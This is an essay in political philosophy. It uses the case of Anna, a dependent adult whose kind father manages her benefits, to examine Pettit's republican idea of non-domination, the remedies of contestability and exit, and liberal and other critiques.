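Contracts reduce the risk by stating what each side must do. Baier considered them an ingenious invention for strangers who are wary of each other, but a poor model for other relationships. They protect people best when both parties can enforce them, which wives, servants, children and slaves historically could not do. They also cover only what the parties have imagined. Baier had no contract forbidding her plumber to blow up the house, and she couldn't have listed the acceptable ways to clear a drain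 without being a plumber herself.

In her lectures *Trust* (1991), Baier considered what would happen if people tried to check everything. A builder may walk off the job if her client queries every move, since he evidently doesn't think she knows her trade. Checkers also need checking, and Baier remarked that a burglar could find no better cover than the police force. People who fear blame can also stop using their judgement. A university administrator who cuts every department by the same percentage is easy to audit, but he has avoided thinking about what the university needs.

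Checks can also put the carer in someone else's power. Kittay describes the early twentieth-century American reformers who won pensions for poor mothers. For the children's sake, the reformers monitored the mothers' sexual conduct, reviewed their housekeeping and tried to change how immigrant women fed their children. The mothers got some money, but they also had to please the reformers.

Baier also pointed out that trust helps conspiracies as well as families, and that exploitation may go unnoticed for years because it is "bland and friendly". Her 1986 article proposes a test. A trust relationship is morally bad to the extent that either party relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew about this reliance. A husband may trust his wife with the children partly because he controls the money and she is afraid of him. If she realised that he was counting on her fear,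 she would have a reason to start working against him, but learning that he was counting on her love for the children would do no harm.

Anna's father could pass or fail Baier's test without any change in his power. He passes if he relies on her affection and she relies on his. He fails if her complaints don't worry him because he knows she has nowhere to go. He could therefore fail without ever having acted against Anna's interests, a possibility Kittay's distinction doesn't cover. But this is still not the republican test, since a father who answers to nobody can pass. By 1991 Baier had come to think the test unusable anyway, arguing that people don't understand one another's motives, or their own, well enough to apply it. That is a problem for anyone who wants to judge a protector mainly by his goodwill, and a bigger one for Anna, who has lived with only one protector and has little to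 compare him with.

Baier advised mixing trust with vigilance but admitted she had no formula for doing so. She thought a surprise visit to check on a babysitter would be insulting, but that it was sensible to arrange to phone a new one during the evening. She admired the American constitution for limiting presidents' terms and exposing them to Congress and the press while leaving Supreme Court judges largely to monitor themselves. To make cooperation last, she recommended, among other things, giving more power to the more vulnerable and providing a place where people could bring grievances.

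The last of these is close to what republicans want for Anna. Baier's objections to constant checking hardly apply to it, because a tribunal that hears complaints doesn't constantly supervise anyone. Her distinction between trust and reliance does suggest one way it could do damage. If Anna's father treated her well only because he feared the tribunal, Anna would be relying on his fear and no longer trusting him. But then she would have had little reason to trust him before. If he would have treated her well in any case, she can go on trusting him with the shopping, the bills and the bus pass, and still take him to the tribunal over the friend.

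## Pettit's theory and its two remedies, 1996 to 2017

A tribunal could protect Anna from a bad decision about her friend. Philip Pettit's theory explains why it would also make her freer, even if her father never made a bad decision. Pettit recalls that he and the criminologist John Braithwaite called this kind of freedom "dominion" in 1990, that he tried "antipower" in 1996, and that he chose "non-domination" for his book *Republicanism* (1997). In *Liberdade como antipoder*, the Portuguese version of the antipower article, Pettit (1996) says that free people are not defenceless against another person's interference. That description suggests a remedy: give dependents defences. The two that matter most for someone like Anna are contestability and exit.

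### The definition, part by part

Pettit's 1997 book defines domination in three parts. One person dominates another to the extent that he has the capacity to interfere with her, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices open to her.

Capacity concerns what Anna's father could do if he chose. He holds the money, so he could stop paying her bus fares this afternoon. Pettit adds that a dominator must know he has the means to interfere. If her father had never realised that he could withhold the benefits, he would not yet have the power to do it.

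Capacity also comes in degrees. In 2024 Pettit listed several things that affect it, including how many obstacles stand in the way and how "psychologically congenial" the person finds intruding. The second gives kindness a small role, since on this account a father who can hardly bear to refuse his daughter anything has slightly less capacity to refuse her. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit had held in *On the People's Terms* (2012) that inner restraint reduces domination only if it disables a person, as a deep neurosis might. Perhaps extreme reluctance gradually becomes inability, but ordinary kindness doesn't come close, since a kind man can say no when he thinks he should.

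The phrase "certain choices" means Anna can be dominated in one part of her life and free in another. Her father controls what she buys and where she travels, but he has no say in how she votes. A remedy can therefore be limited to one kind of choice. If the benefits office sent her a bus pass directly, he would lose most of his power over where she goes but keep his power over what she buys.

It also matters whose money Anna's father is using. Pettit does not count the offer of a reward as interference if the other person can refuse it, because the offer adds an option and leaves the old ones in place. If her father says he will pay for a holiday out of his own savings if she gives up her friend, he is making an offer, even if it is an unkind one, but if he says he will withhold her benefits unless she gives up the friend, he is making a threat. When he keeps his money and her benefits together,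 Anna may find it hard to tell an offer from a threat.

### Three readings of "arbitrary"

The middle part of the definition matters most, because anyone who looks after Anna's money can interfere with her choices. The question is what makes this power arbitrary. Republicans have given three answers, which can be called the procedural, interest-tracking and control readings.

The political theorist Frank Lovett defends the procedural reading, on which power is arbitrary unless rules, procedures or goals known to everyone concerned reliably constrain it. The local authority might, for example, publish a code for guardians that sets a fixed weekly allowance, requires two quotes for any large purchase and bans visitors after eight. If it audited all guardians and replaced those who broke the code, Anna's father could no longer do as he likes.

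Lovett tested this reading on a much harder case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. A powerful group rules others for its own benefit. The others, too weak to challenge it, ask only that it write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them, and it agrees. Lovett thought in 2010 that even a system like apartheid might cease to be dominating if it kept strictly to explicit rules, although it would still be oppressive. This is hard to accept, but he was right that the rules would change something, since members of the subordinate groups would know where they stood and no individual official could add cruelties of his own. They would still have no say over what the rules contained. Similarly, the code for guardians might forbid everything Anna cares about.

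In 1997, Pettit considered interference arbitrary unless something forces it to track the interests and ideas of the person who suffers it. In *The Determinacy of Republican Policy*, Pettit (2006) explains that these interests are the ones she is disposed to avow, whether or not an expert thinks she ought to have them. He also explains that something must force the interferer to track them because he might otherwise do so by luck. Anna's father tracks her interests closely, but his power is still arbitrary, however well he uses it, because nothing forces him to track them.

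In 2012 Pettit replaced "arbitrary" interference with "uncontrolled" interference in his definition of domination. McBride (2015) explains in *Freedom as non-domination* that "arbitrary" suggests caprice, yet a government could discriminate against a minority with perfect consistency. "Uncontrolled" fits the control reading, on which power stops being arbitrary to the extent that the people subject to it control it, directly or indirectly. For example, Andrea, who gave Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard, controls his power to refuse her because he holds the keys on her instructions.

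The interest-tracking and control readings usually give the same result, but they can differ in the case of a kind guardian. Suppose a court appoints an inspector who is very good at working out what Anna wants. Every month the inspector studies the receipts, talks to the neighbours and tells Anna's father what to change, and he will lose the guardianship if he disobeys. Anna has never met the inspector and cannot summon or dismiss her. This supervision reliably forces her father to serve the interests Anna would avow, so he passes the interest-tracking test. But he fails the control test because Anna has no control over him or the inspector.

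| Anna's father is | Do known rules constrain him? | Does something force him to serve interests she would avow? | Does Anna have control over his power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| kind and answers to nobody | No | No | No |
| bound by a code that ignores her wishes | Yes | No | No |
| under the inspector | Yes, if the inspector's rules are public | Yes | No |
| answerable to a tribunal Anna can call on | Yes | Yes | Yes, over decisions she can contest |

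Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky had made a similar point about governments. If tracking people's interests were enough, they argued, a benevolent dictator could pass the test with laws that his subjects had no part in making or contesting. McBride replies that the word "forced" was always there to rule this out. It does rule out a dictator who is merely well-meaning, but not obviously one whom some other body forces to govern well, and Anna's father is in the same position as that second dictator.

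The trouble with his position is that the inspector now has much of the power he used to have. If she stops reading the receipts, or decides that she knows better than Anna what Anna wants, Anna can do nothing about it. A second inspector could watch the first, but the chain of officials has to stop somewhere, and on the control reading it should lead back to Anna. Someone who prefers the interest-tracking reading can answer that the chain may be reliable wherever it stops, and that Anna might gladly leave the supervising to a good inspector. Anna might well be better off, but someone else would still be deciding for her what she wanted.

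Scholars disagree about how far Pettit moved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he changed the word only because the new one was clearer. McBride thinks the change brought out an important point, that people can be free from domination by the state only if they share in controlling it. Pettit's 2006 reply to a critic falls between these views. He already described non-arbitrary interference as interference that the person suffering it controls, but he explained this control as the interferer being forced to track her interests. He compared the interferer to the sailors who kept Ulysses tied to the mast. On the 2006 wording, Anna would seem to control her father under the inspector, though she has never given an instruction. The comparison suggests she would not, because the sailors were obeying Ulysses's own orders. By 2012 the control had to belong to the people subject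 to the power, which made a difference in Anna's case but not in most others.

Pettit thinks that a people can control a government that takes most decisions without consulting them, provided they can choose who governs and challenge what it does. Under the control reading, Anna could likewise leave the bills to her father and keep the power to stop him when she objects. If she had to direct everything he did with her money, he would be her assistant and no longer her guardian, and she may not want to run her affairs that way. People too young or too ill to object need something else.

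### How much protection is enough

No safeguard makes interference impossible, so republicans need to say when a dependent has enough protection. Under Pettit's *eyeball test*, people have enough when they can look each other in the eye and have no good reason, "by local standards", to be afraid or deferential.

The test depends on the reasons people have to defer, not on how they feel. A timid woman passes even if she trembles before her father, provided he has no hold over her. If he controls all her money, she fails, however bravely she defies him. Pettit does not count the wish to win someone's affection as a relevant reason, because it does not come from that person's power to interfere. If Anna laughs at her father's jokes because she is fond of him, she has nothing to complain of. If she also has reason to laugh because her bus pass depends on his good mood, she fails the test, even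 if she would have laughed anyway.

The kinder Anna's father is, the less reason she has to fear him. But however kind he is, she has some reason to keep his favor as long as he can refuse her and enforce his refusal. If the test shows anything wrong with her situation, it is that she has this reason to keep his favor.

One weakness of the test is the phrase "by local standards". In a town where everyone expects daughters of any age to give way to their fathers, people may take Anna's deference for good manners. McBride thinks local standards may be the only realistic way to apply an ideal of equal respect, since abstract principles seldom determine which relationships violate it. That is probably true of small matters, such as who speaks first at dinner, but in larger ones, relying on local standards risks excusing the deference that the test is meant to expose.

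The test also limits what dependents can demand. Pettit says that people can pass it without absolute protection, and that nobody needs protection against trivial penalties. He also allows that social norms can provide some of the protection. If the neighbours would shun a father who kept his daughter from her friends, and he knows it, she has some security even without a court. She has less if he makes most of his decisions in private.

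Where norms are not enough, laws are needed. Some of the laws Pettit recommends, such as those against assault and fraud, protect everybody. Others protect people in particularly vulnerable positions, either by giving them rights as spouses or workers or by giving them ways to protect themselves, such as divorce and trade unions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the options more simply, into curbing a master's arbitrary power, which contestability does, and reducing his subjects' dependency on him, which exit does.

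### What it takes to contest a decision

Pettit wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's first entry on republicanism, published in 2003. He begins by asking readers to think how they feel when their welfare depends on other people's decisions and they have "no come-back". He mentions that a come-back might be found in a network of mutual friends, so it need not be a lawsuit. But most of what he says about contesting decisions concerns governments. He asks that officials give reasons the public can debate, that everyone have an equal opportunity to object, and that there be forums to hear the objections. A household has no press or opposition party, so more has to be spelled out about how Anna, for example, could contest her father's decision to stop paying for her weekly trip to see her friend.

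Anna first needs *notice*, because she can't contest a decision unless she knows that somebody has made one. If her father falsely tells her that the bus no longer runs, this is a kind of interference, but she won't recognize it because she will blame the bus company. McBride reports that in 1997 Pettit thought domination had to be common knowledge between the parties. He has since accepted that people may learn only afterwards that they were in someone's power. The later view seems right, and it means that notice can't always come from the protector. A bank statement addressed to Anna, which somebody other than her father could explain, would tell her things he might not.

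The daughter also needs to know her father's reasons for not letting her see a friend. "Because I think it's best" gives her nothing to dispute, but if he says that the friend has been taking her money, she can show what she spent it on. Pettit wants governments to justify their decisions by considerations that all sides accept as relevant, so that critics can challenge how relevant and how strong those considerations are. It is reasonable to ask a father why his adult daughter may not see somebody, though a household can't be as formal as a government, and nobody should have to justify buying one brand of soap over another.

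Anna also needs an *independent forum*. An uncle who always sides with her father would not do, nor would an office she could reach only by asking her father for the fare, or one that accepted complaints only as formal letters, which she finds hard to write. Pettit includes access to reliable legal advice among the things the state should provide. For Anna, that would have to mean someone who sits down with her and helps her say what she wants.

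The forum must have *power to reverse* what her father decided. If it can only make recommendations, he is free to ignore them, and Anna depends on his goodwill again. An advisory body may still achieve something by embarrassing him. A reversal that comes too late also does little good, because no tribunal can give back a year of missed visits. The forum should therefore be able to restore the trips while it considers the case.

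Last, she needs *protection from reprisal*, the most difficult of the five to supply. Anna may win her case and then find that the summer holiday is off. A tribunal could perhaps deal with that, but it could not order her father to be cheerful with her. In 2006 Pettit noted the claim that formal intervention against domestic abuse can make the abuse worse. If so, he thought, the only hope might lie with groups in civil society that the state can support but can't replace. Dependents are also less likely to use the tribunal the more they stand to lose by annoying their protectors, so it may miss many of the people who need it most. Pettit says that law cannot do its part against domination unless people are "brave enough to banish timidity", which is a lot to ask of someone who lives with the man she has complained about.

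None of this guarantees that Anna will get her way. Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test" for laws that some citizens dislike. The losing side should have reason to think that it was merely unlucky and that the result did not come from a hostile or indifferent will. A similar test can apply to Anna. If the tribunal listens to her and finds that the friend has been stealing, she may lose her weekly trips, but through a fair hearing rather than her father's decision alone.

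Contestability has limits even when all five conditions hold. Anna's father makes dozens of small decisions every week, and no tribunal will hear a case about each of them. Together, they may shape her life more than the dispute over the friend does. He also keeps the initiative, because she can only object to what he does. And she has to keep living with him while the tribunal decides.

### What it takes to leave

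In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to a firm or organisation that is getting worse. Its customers or members can leave (exit) or try to change things from within (voice). Voice is a wider idea than contestability, because it includes grumbling to someone who has no duty to listen. Hirschman thought that a credible threat to leave makes complaints more effective, but he also saw that easy exit could silence complaint. He had noticed that Nigeria's railways remained poor despite competition from lorries. The customers who would have complained most effectively had moved their goods to the roads, and those who still needed the trains had lost their best advocates.

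In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), Lovett made exit part of the theory of domination itself. He held that a person depends on a relationship to the extent that leaving it would be costly. By this measure, a worker who could easily find an equally good job hardly depends on her employer, and probably not enough for the employer to dominate her. Lovett also required that the dominator have more power than the person he dominates, a condition he later dropped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that power and exit cost are not separate, because people often have power over others by controlling something those others can't get elsewhere. Either way, exit costs can be estimated at least roughly, unlike a protector's goodwill.

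In an invented example, Beth pays a firm to manage her bills and letters, and its service is worth 100 to her after she has paid for it. The best rival would be worth 70, but moving would cost her 25 in fees, time and lost records, leaving her with 45. She will therefore stay as long as the present service is worth more than 45, which means that she will bear a loss of up to 55 before leaving. In general, the loss a user will bear equals the difference in value between the two services plus the cost of moving.

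| Present service | Best rival | Cost of moving | What Beth has if she leaves | Loss she will bear before leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 25 | 45 | 55 |
| 100 | 70 | 5 | 65 | 35 |
| 100 | 90 | 25 | 65 | 35 |
| 100 | 90 | 5 | 85 | 15 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The firm can impose this loss however it likes, such as by raising the price, letting the work get worse or ignoring Beth's instructions. A kind firm won't do any of these, but the 55 still measures how badly it could treat her without losing her.

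Suppose a regulator makes the firm hand over Beth's records in a form that any rival can use, which cuts her cost of moving from 25 to 5. She will now accept a loss of only 35 before she leaves. The firm has less discretion than before but still has a lot. Even if moving cost nothing, the firm could impose a loss of 30, because the rival isn't as good. Improving the rival from 70 to 90 would help Beth as much as cutting the cost of moving by 20 did. Rules that make switching easier therefore do little for people whose alternatives are poor.

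Oddly, this sum implies that the firm makes Beth more dependent on it by treating her better. If it improves its service until it is worth 120 to her, with the rival still at 70 and moving still at 25, the loss she will bear before leaving rises from 55 to 75. The firm can then take more away from her, but it would be perverse to call this bad for her, since the worst she would put up with is still 45. Anna's affectionate father is in the same position as the firm, because a home like hers would be hard to match.

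Robert Taylor, another political theorist, made the fullest case for exit in *Exit Left* (2017). He thought that republicans had relied too much on voice, and that competition can restrain the powerful much as the rule of law does. An employer who competes with many others for the same workers can't act on his whims for long, because the workers will go elsewhere without having to prove anything to a tribunal. Taylor did not expect this to happen by itself, so he wanted the state to promote competition and help people pay the costs of leaving. He applied the argument to marriages and governments as well as to jobs. His approach would suit Beth, since she could leave without writing a complaint or waiting for a ruling.

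Her example also shows that exit does little against a single act she can't undo, though it protects her against treatment that gets gradually worse, as long as she notices. If the firm sends a private letter to her employer, she can leave the next day, but her employer will already have read it. Her threat to leave also has little effect on a firm that would lose little if she left. If the firm can tell which users are likely to leave, it may treat them well and the rest badly, much as the Nigerian railways had little to fear from the customers who were stuck with them.

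The rival may also have unchecked power of its own. Roman slaves who fled a cruel owner could hope only for another owner, and nineteenth-century American labour activists made a similar point about working for wages. One of them wrote that because a few people owned the land and the tools, the worker could not produce "without giving himself a boss, or master". He could leave any particular boss, but he would then have to find another. Some republicans would therefore pay everyone an unconditional basic income, so that people could manage for a while without an employer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett is one of them and Taylor takes the contrary view.

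A better-funded alternative could reduce what Anna would lose by leaving home, and a trial month elsewhere could reduce her uncertainty about it, but neither could replace her family. Exit is weakest as a remedy in close relationships, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

### Why goodwill is not a check

Contestability and exit support each other. If Anna has somewhere else to live, she can complain about her father with less at risk, and he has a reason not to punish her for it. Access to a tribunal helps her leave on fair terms. Without it, he could say she is free to go but keep her papers or delay handing over her money. The tribunal can also settle a single dispute without requiring her to end the relationship, which most people who object to a parent's decision don't want to do.

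Anna's father could offer her both remedies himself. He could promise to let her uncle decide whenever they disagree, and to help her move out if she ever wanted to. Republicans would not count these promises as checks, because he could break them just when Anna needed him to keep them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett denied in 2010 that self-regulation by the powerful reduces domination at all. That may go too far, since a promise made in front of the whole family is harder to break than one made in private, and Pettit himself gives social norms some weight. But in that case the family's disapproval, not his self-regulation, would hold him to his promise.

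Goodwill is also an unreliable restraint on a protector, even if unused power makes no one unfree. Anna's father stopped the visits because he loves her and believes that her friend is bad for her. A more indifferent man might have let them continue. When a protector is sure that he is acting for someone's good, his goodwill may be what makes him overrule her, and then only something other than his goodwill can stop him.

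The outside checks depend on people too. The tribunal could be lazy or always side with parents, and the family Anna moved to could be worse than the one she left. Pettit faces the same difficulty with the state, which has to be powerful enough to protect people from one another and could therefore dominate them itself. His answer is to divide power among several bodies that can check each other, and to let citizens challenge and replace officeholders. For Anna, this might mean that one body pays her benefits, another hears her complaints, and an adviser who works for neither visits her occasionally. Those are a lot of safeguards for one household, and a republican could reasonably accept fewer if her father objected to none of her friends and she had another home she could go to.

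A kind father can help, though, by permanently giving up some of his power. He could arrange for part of Anna's money, enough for bus fares and a few outings, to go into an account that only she can draw on, on terms he can't change without her consent. He could still advise her against seeing her friend, and she might listen. But he could no longer stop her by refusing to pay the bus fare, because she could pay it herself.

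## Whether unused power is a wrong, 2007 to 2026

Republicans and most of their critics would welcome an account that only Anna can draw on, but for different reasons. Republicans think it takes her out of her father's power, and that this benefits her even if he would always have paid the bus fare. Liberal critics think that power over someone matters only because its holder might use it, so if her father would never have refused the fare, they think the account changes little. The disagreement matters in practice because checks take time and money and sometimes damage affection, and somebody has to decide whether a reliable protector needs them.

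### The liberal sum

The liberal theorists Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have worked out this reply in detail. On their view, a person's freedom depends on which combinations of actions are open to her, now and later, and a combination counts for less the more likely it is that someone would prevent it. *Domination and Freedom* illustrates the point about combinations with a highwayman who demands your money or your life. You can still keep either one, but you can't keep both.

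This accounts for many republican examples. The slave who flatters his master can't both speak his mind and stay safe, so he has lost a combination of actions even if the master never hits him. A slave with a kind master has lost something too, because the master's mood may change. Carter and Shnayderman (2018) point out in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"* that someone less accommodating may also take the master's place. They quote Kramer's advice that the best way to make the use of oppressive power less likely is usually to stop people accumulating it. Liberals can therefore favour many of the same checks as republicans.

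Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, asked why the two sides agree so often. Having power over people and being likely to interfere with them might be the same thing, or they might be different things that usually go together. If they are different, it should be possible to imagine one without the other. Kramer imagined a giant, born in an ordinary village, who is strong and clever enough to rule everybody in it but loathes the idea and goes to live alone in the hills. She will almost certainly never interfere with the villagers, and Kramer thinks it would be wrong to say that she makes them unfree.

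In 2007, Robert Goodin and the philosopher Frank Jackson argued that the likelihood of interference, rather than its mere possibility, threatens freedom. This fits the concern about abuse that seems to lie behind Goodin's vulnerability principle.

Suppose Anna's father, whom nobody checks, has a 0.1 percent chance each year of doing her lasting harm, perhaps by losing her savings. The only other candidate is a careless cousin, who has a 5 percent chance each year of doing such harm. But the cousin would answer to a tribunal that put things right nine times out of ten, which leaves a yearly risk of 0.5 percent. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one lasting harm is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3 percent, with her father, and 1 − 0.995³⁰, or about 14 percent, with the cousin.

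Anna is nearly five times safer with her father than under the alternative, so someone who cares only about the probability of harm will choose him. Republicans may well choose him too, but they have to explain what is still wrong with the arrangement.

They can start by asking why Anna may not have both her father and the tribunal. Having both would cut her risk to 0.01 percent a year, or about 0.3 percent over thirty years. Liberals would count this as a small improvement, but they might give it up if the tribunal was expensive or strained relations at home.

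The figures also hold only if Anna's father stays in charge. Suppose there is about a 0.4 percent chance each year that his power passes to someone who harms her at once. The yearly risk of leaving him unchecked then rises to 0.5 percent, the same as with the cousin. Over thirty years, a yearly chance of 0.4 percent adds up to about 11 percent, or one in nine. Anna is thirty-four, and her father will probably die or become too frail to manage her money within that time. If one in nine of his possible successors would harm her, and nobody would check them either, she would have been about as safe with the cousin. If a harmful successor had a 20 percent chance of harming her each year, instead of doing so at once, the risk over thirty years would still be about 12.5 percent.

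Sidney made the same point about Solomon's heir. Unlike a father's kindness, a tribunal can outlast the person it supervises. So a liberal who includes Anna's whole life in the sum may want the tribunal without accepting anything the republicans say about unused power.

### What the sum leaves out

Republicans do care about probability, as Lovett and Pettit explain in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019). They want people's protection to be as reliable as possible, but they ask how likely it is that a powerful person will not interfere, *whatever he wants to do*. For Anna's guardians, the question is how likely harm would be to last if the guardian set out to cause it. The last column of the table gives this probability, assuming the tribunal is as good at undoing malicious harm as careless harm.

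| Anna's guardian | Risk of lasting harm each year | Risk over thirty years | Chance that harm lasts if he sets out to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father, unchecked | 0.1% | 3% | 100% |
| Father, with a tribunal | 0.01% | 0.3% | 10% |
| Careless cousin, with a tribunal | 0.5% | 14% | 10% |
| Father, unchecked, with a 0.4% yearly chance of a harmful successor | 0.5% | 14% | 100% |

Liberals think only the first two columns of figures matter, while republicans think Anna's freedom depends on the last one. Pettit thinks Anna has reason to worry about her father's power itself, but a liberal will ask why she should worry about harm that almost certainly won't happen.

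One answer is that Anna's father is unlike the giant in the hills. The villagers need nothing from the giant and can go for years without thinking about her. But Anna can visit her friend only if her father gives her the fare, so every week she has to ask and he has to decide, even if he always says yes.

Carter could accept this, because "visiting her friend without asking" is something Anna might want to do and can't. By his own measure she is less free, regardless of how likely future harm is. Much of the republican objection to kind protectors can be put this way, since people who depend on a protector usually have to ask for things. Liberals who treat a kind protector as only a small risk have overlooked an existing restriction.

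The two views still differ about a father who pays all of Anna's benefits into her account each month, unasked, and could stop but never would. *Domination and Freedom* quotes a similar case from Boudewijn de Bruin. In a country without working laws, Tania stands in front of the lift in Sue's building. She could keep Sue from the button, but she always steps aside. Liberals say Sue is exactly as free as if Tania weren't there, and republicans say she is less free. The republican claim seems weakest in cases like this, where the power makes no difference to what Sue does or has to consider.

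Liberals also face an awkward case. Imagine a slave whose generous owner rarely asks her to work and lets her use whatever she likes. She has no trade, and if he freed her she would be destitute, with people constantly making her leave places or keeping her out of them. She can do more as a slave than she could if freed, so by the liberal measure she is freer as a slave. Carter and Kramer can reply that such slaves were very rare, but the verdict is still hard to accept. *Domination and Freedom* proposes a compromise in which domination needn't reduce how much freedom someone has but does make that freedom less valuable. A liberal could then say that the slave has many options but that they are worth less to her because she has an owner.

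Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, thinks this part of the debate is close to a stand-off over words. Both sides accept that the master could interfere but won't; republicans emphasize that he could, and liberals that he won't. Simpson may be right about the word "freedom", but people who stop arguing about it still have to decide how much inconvenience to accept for a check that a kind protector may never need.

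### If possibility is enough, nobody is free

Critics also object that if Anna is unfree because her father could harm her, however unlikely that is, then everyone seems to be unfree. Carter and Shnayderman point out that a waiter could poison you, a driver could run you over at a crossing, and your spouse could stab you in your sleep.

Carter and Shnayderman aim these examples mainly at Christian List and Laura Valentini, who hold that any robustly possible constraint limits freedom, whether or not the power behind it is arbitrary. Pettit has an easier answer, because a waiter who poisons a customer goes to prison and so can't interfere with impunity. But Carter and Shnayderman think he still faces a version of the problem, because there is always some chance that a group will seize the state and get unchecked power over everybody. If that possibility is enough to make people unfree, no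 republic can make them free.

According to *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, Pettit answered in 2008 that when someone already has unchecked power, even an improbable use of it matters, but when someone might acquire such power, the threat matters only in proportion to how likely it is. Anna's father already has unchecked power, whereas the people who might one day seize the state would still have to acquire it.

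Kramer objects that the chance of acquiring power is always a matter of degree. That is true, but it doesn't show that Pettit has drawn the line in the wrong place. Someone who objects to living under another person's will has a good reason to treat Anna's father differently from the future dictator, because Anna has to live with what her father decides, while the dictator decides nothing about her and may never exist.

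Pettit's line helps less with distant people who already have enormous power. Gerald Gaus imagined a former Soviet general who, in the 1990s, kept a battery of nuclear missiles in working order as a hobby. Gaus, who had never heard of him, was a little less safe than he supposed. It seems strange to add that Gaus was also less free, and that he became freer on the day the general gave up his hobby. Some republicans reply that domination requires a social relationship in which one party has to take account of the other. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* rejects this reply, because people can be in someone's power without knowing it, and accepts that the general did make people unfree. On that view, the case reveals a gap in the institutions that should have controlled the missiles.

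This is consistent, but it stretches "unfree" to cover a danger that most people would call a security problem. Anna knows who holds her money and sees him at breakfast, so republicans who judge her case the same way as the general's make their complaint on her behalf sound more far-fetched than it is.

### Simpson's three masters

Simpson's more ambitious argument applies to the republicans' own remedy. He imagines a slave with three masters. No master could overpower him alone, but any two could do it together. In one version, one master wants to attack the slave and the other two refuse to help. The slave is clearly at their mercy, because he is safe only as long as both keep refusing. In another version, all three are kind. The only difference is what one master wants, and republicans say that a master's wishes don't affect whether his slave is free. So they ought to say that three kind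 masters who have never thought of acting together still dominate him.

Simpson gives a more realistic case from rural India, where people from higher castes have lynched Dalits, once called "untouchables", for taking water from a shared well. A strong young Dalit with a knife can defend himself against any single attacker, but if an angry Brahmin looks for someone to join him, the Dalit depends on the other villagers to refuse. If everyone in the village came to reject the caste system, he could draw water without worrying about an attack. But only the villagers' convictions would have changed, and Pettit doesn't count convictions as a check.

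Everyone lives among people who could gang up on them, so by this reasoning no one is ever free. Simpson thinks republicans can't reply that people who haven't joined forces have no joint power, because their own theory depends on such a power. Pettit relies on the people to keep the state in check by being ready to resist it, and they must have that ability before they organise. Simpson compares them to holidaymakers who can save a struggling swimmer by forming a human chain, even though they haven't yet linked arms. If the people can check the state in this way, they can also overpower any individual, and if they can't, the state is unchecked. Simpson concludes that individuals are dominated either way.

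If he is right, the republican advice to Anna still leaves her dependent on the decency of some of the people meant to protect her. She can take her father to a tribunal, but its members could side with him, and so could the adviser who visits her and the official who pays her benefits. Another body to watch them would only add people who might join in. If republicans accept these people's decency as protection, they need to explain why her father's decency doesn't count.

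Simpson concludes that freedom has to be compatible with relying on other people's self-restraint, and that it needs *civic virtue*, the willingness of citizens and officials to refrain from wronging one another. He considers whether social norms could replace civic virtue, since people disapprove of bad behaviour without deciding to. He answers that disapproval alone doesn't stop many thieves, let alone murderers, so someone has to be willing to punish them.

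### What a group needs before it has power

Lovett and Pettit reply that a group needs certain conditions in order to act together. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could attack her successfully together, and two of them would like to. They can't do it unless each knows that the other wants to and both know of a plan, such as a place and time to meet. Finding out whether a neighbour is willing is risky, because a man who asks for help attacking joggers will usually get into trouble. Until these conditions hold, the two are only a potential team, and Lovett and Pettit deny that a potential team dominates anyone.

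Some groups meet the conditions without having planned anything together. Lovett and Pettit describe a Black customer entering a café full of white people in the American South in the early twentieth century. Everyone there knows that if one of them tells him to leave, the others will back that person up. They dominate him even if they let him drink his coffee. In an ordinary café today, a customer who shouted at a stranger to get out could not expect that support.

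The same test explains how the people could check a government without being able to crush any individual they chose. In a healthy democracy, someone who protests against a stolen election can expect others to join in, and organisations are ready to lead them. If he instead called on the nation to persecute his neighbour, the people who would have joined his protest would be more likely to oppose him.

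This seems enough to defeat the claim that republican freedom is impossible, because people who could form a gang haven't necessarily formed one. But the argument works much better for a nation or a park than for small groups. Lovett and Pettit admit that three masters who know one another could very easily come to an understanding, and that the slave might sensibly fear them or defer to them before they did. They say he has reason to fear the *probability* that the masters will become able to dominate him. This answer favors the liberal side. It also means that a person can have good reason to flatter someone who doesn't yet dominate him, so flattery is weaker evidence of domination than republicans sometimes suggest.

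A tribunal in a small town may be closer to the three masters than to the joggers' park. If its members play cards with Anna's father every Thursday, they could easily agree to ignore her complaints. She is better protected if they don't know her father, hear her case in public and expect someone else to review their decision. These safeguards don't rule out a conspiracy, but each makes it harder for the members to find out who would join one.

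Simpson is also right that republicans can't do without virtue. When Lovett and Pettit explain why a mob won't form, they mention norms and the condemnation a troublemaker would face, so they are relying on what other citizens believe is right. Anna's freedom depends on people's decency whichever theory is true. But her father can cut her off just by changing his mind, whereas under a well-designed set of checks, several people would have to turn against her, find one another and agree on a plan. That gives republicans a reason to discount his goodwill, even though they still have to rely on other people's.

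### Kolodny on being set beneath another person

The philosopher Niko Kolodny accepts that something is wrong with the kind master even if he will never interfere, but thinks republicans have misdescribed it. In *The Pecking Order* (2024), a short account of his 2023 book of the same name, Kolodny says there is a distinctive objection to being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy. He had already argued in *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy* (2022) that people's rights against invasion and their interest in better lives do not explain some familiar complaints, and suggested that these complaints are really about being inferior to another individual.

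Pettit sets out Kolodny's theory in his paper of September 2026. For Kolodny, one person may stand above another because he has power over her, because he has more power than she does over other people, or because others show him more respect for no good reason. Anna's father has power over her, but Kolodny thinks that power alone doesn't make her his inferior. It must also show in how they behave or feel, which can happen in any of three ways. The father may exercise the power. He may welcome having it, for instance by enjoying the presents she gives him to keep him happy. Or Anna may submit to it, by being afraid of what he could do or by feeling grateful that he doesn't do it.

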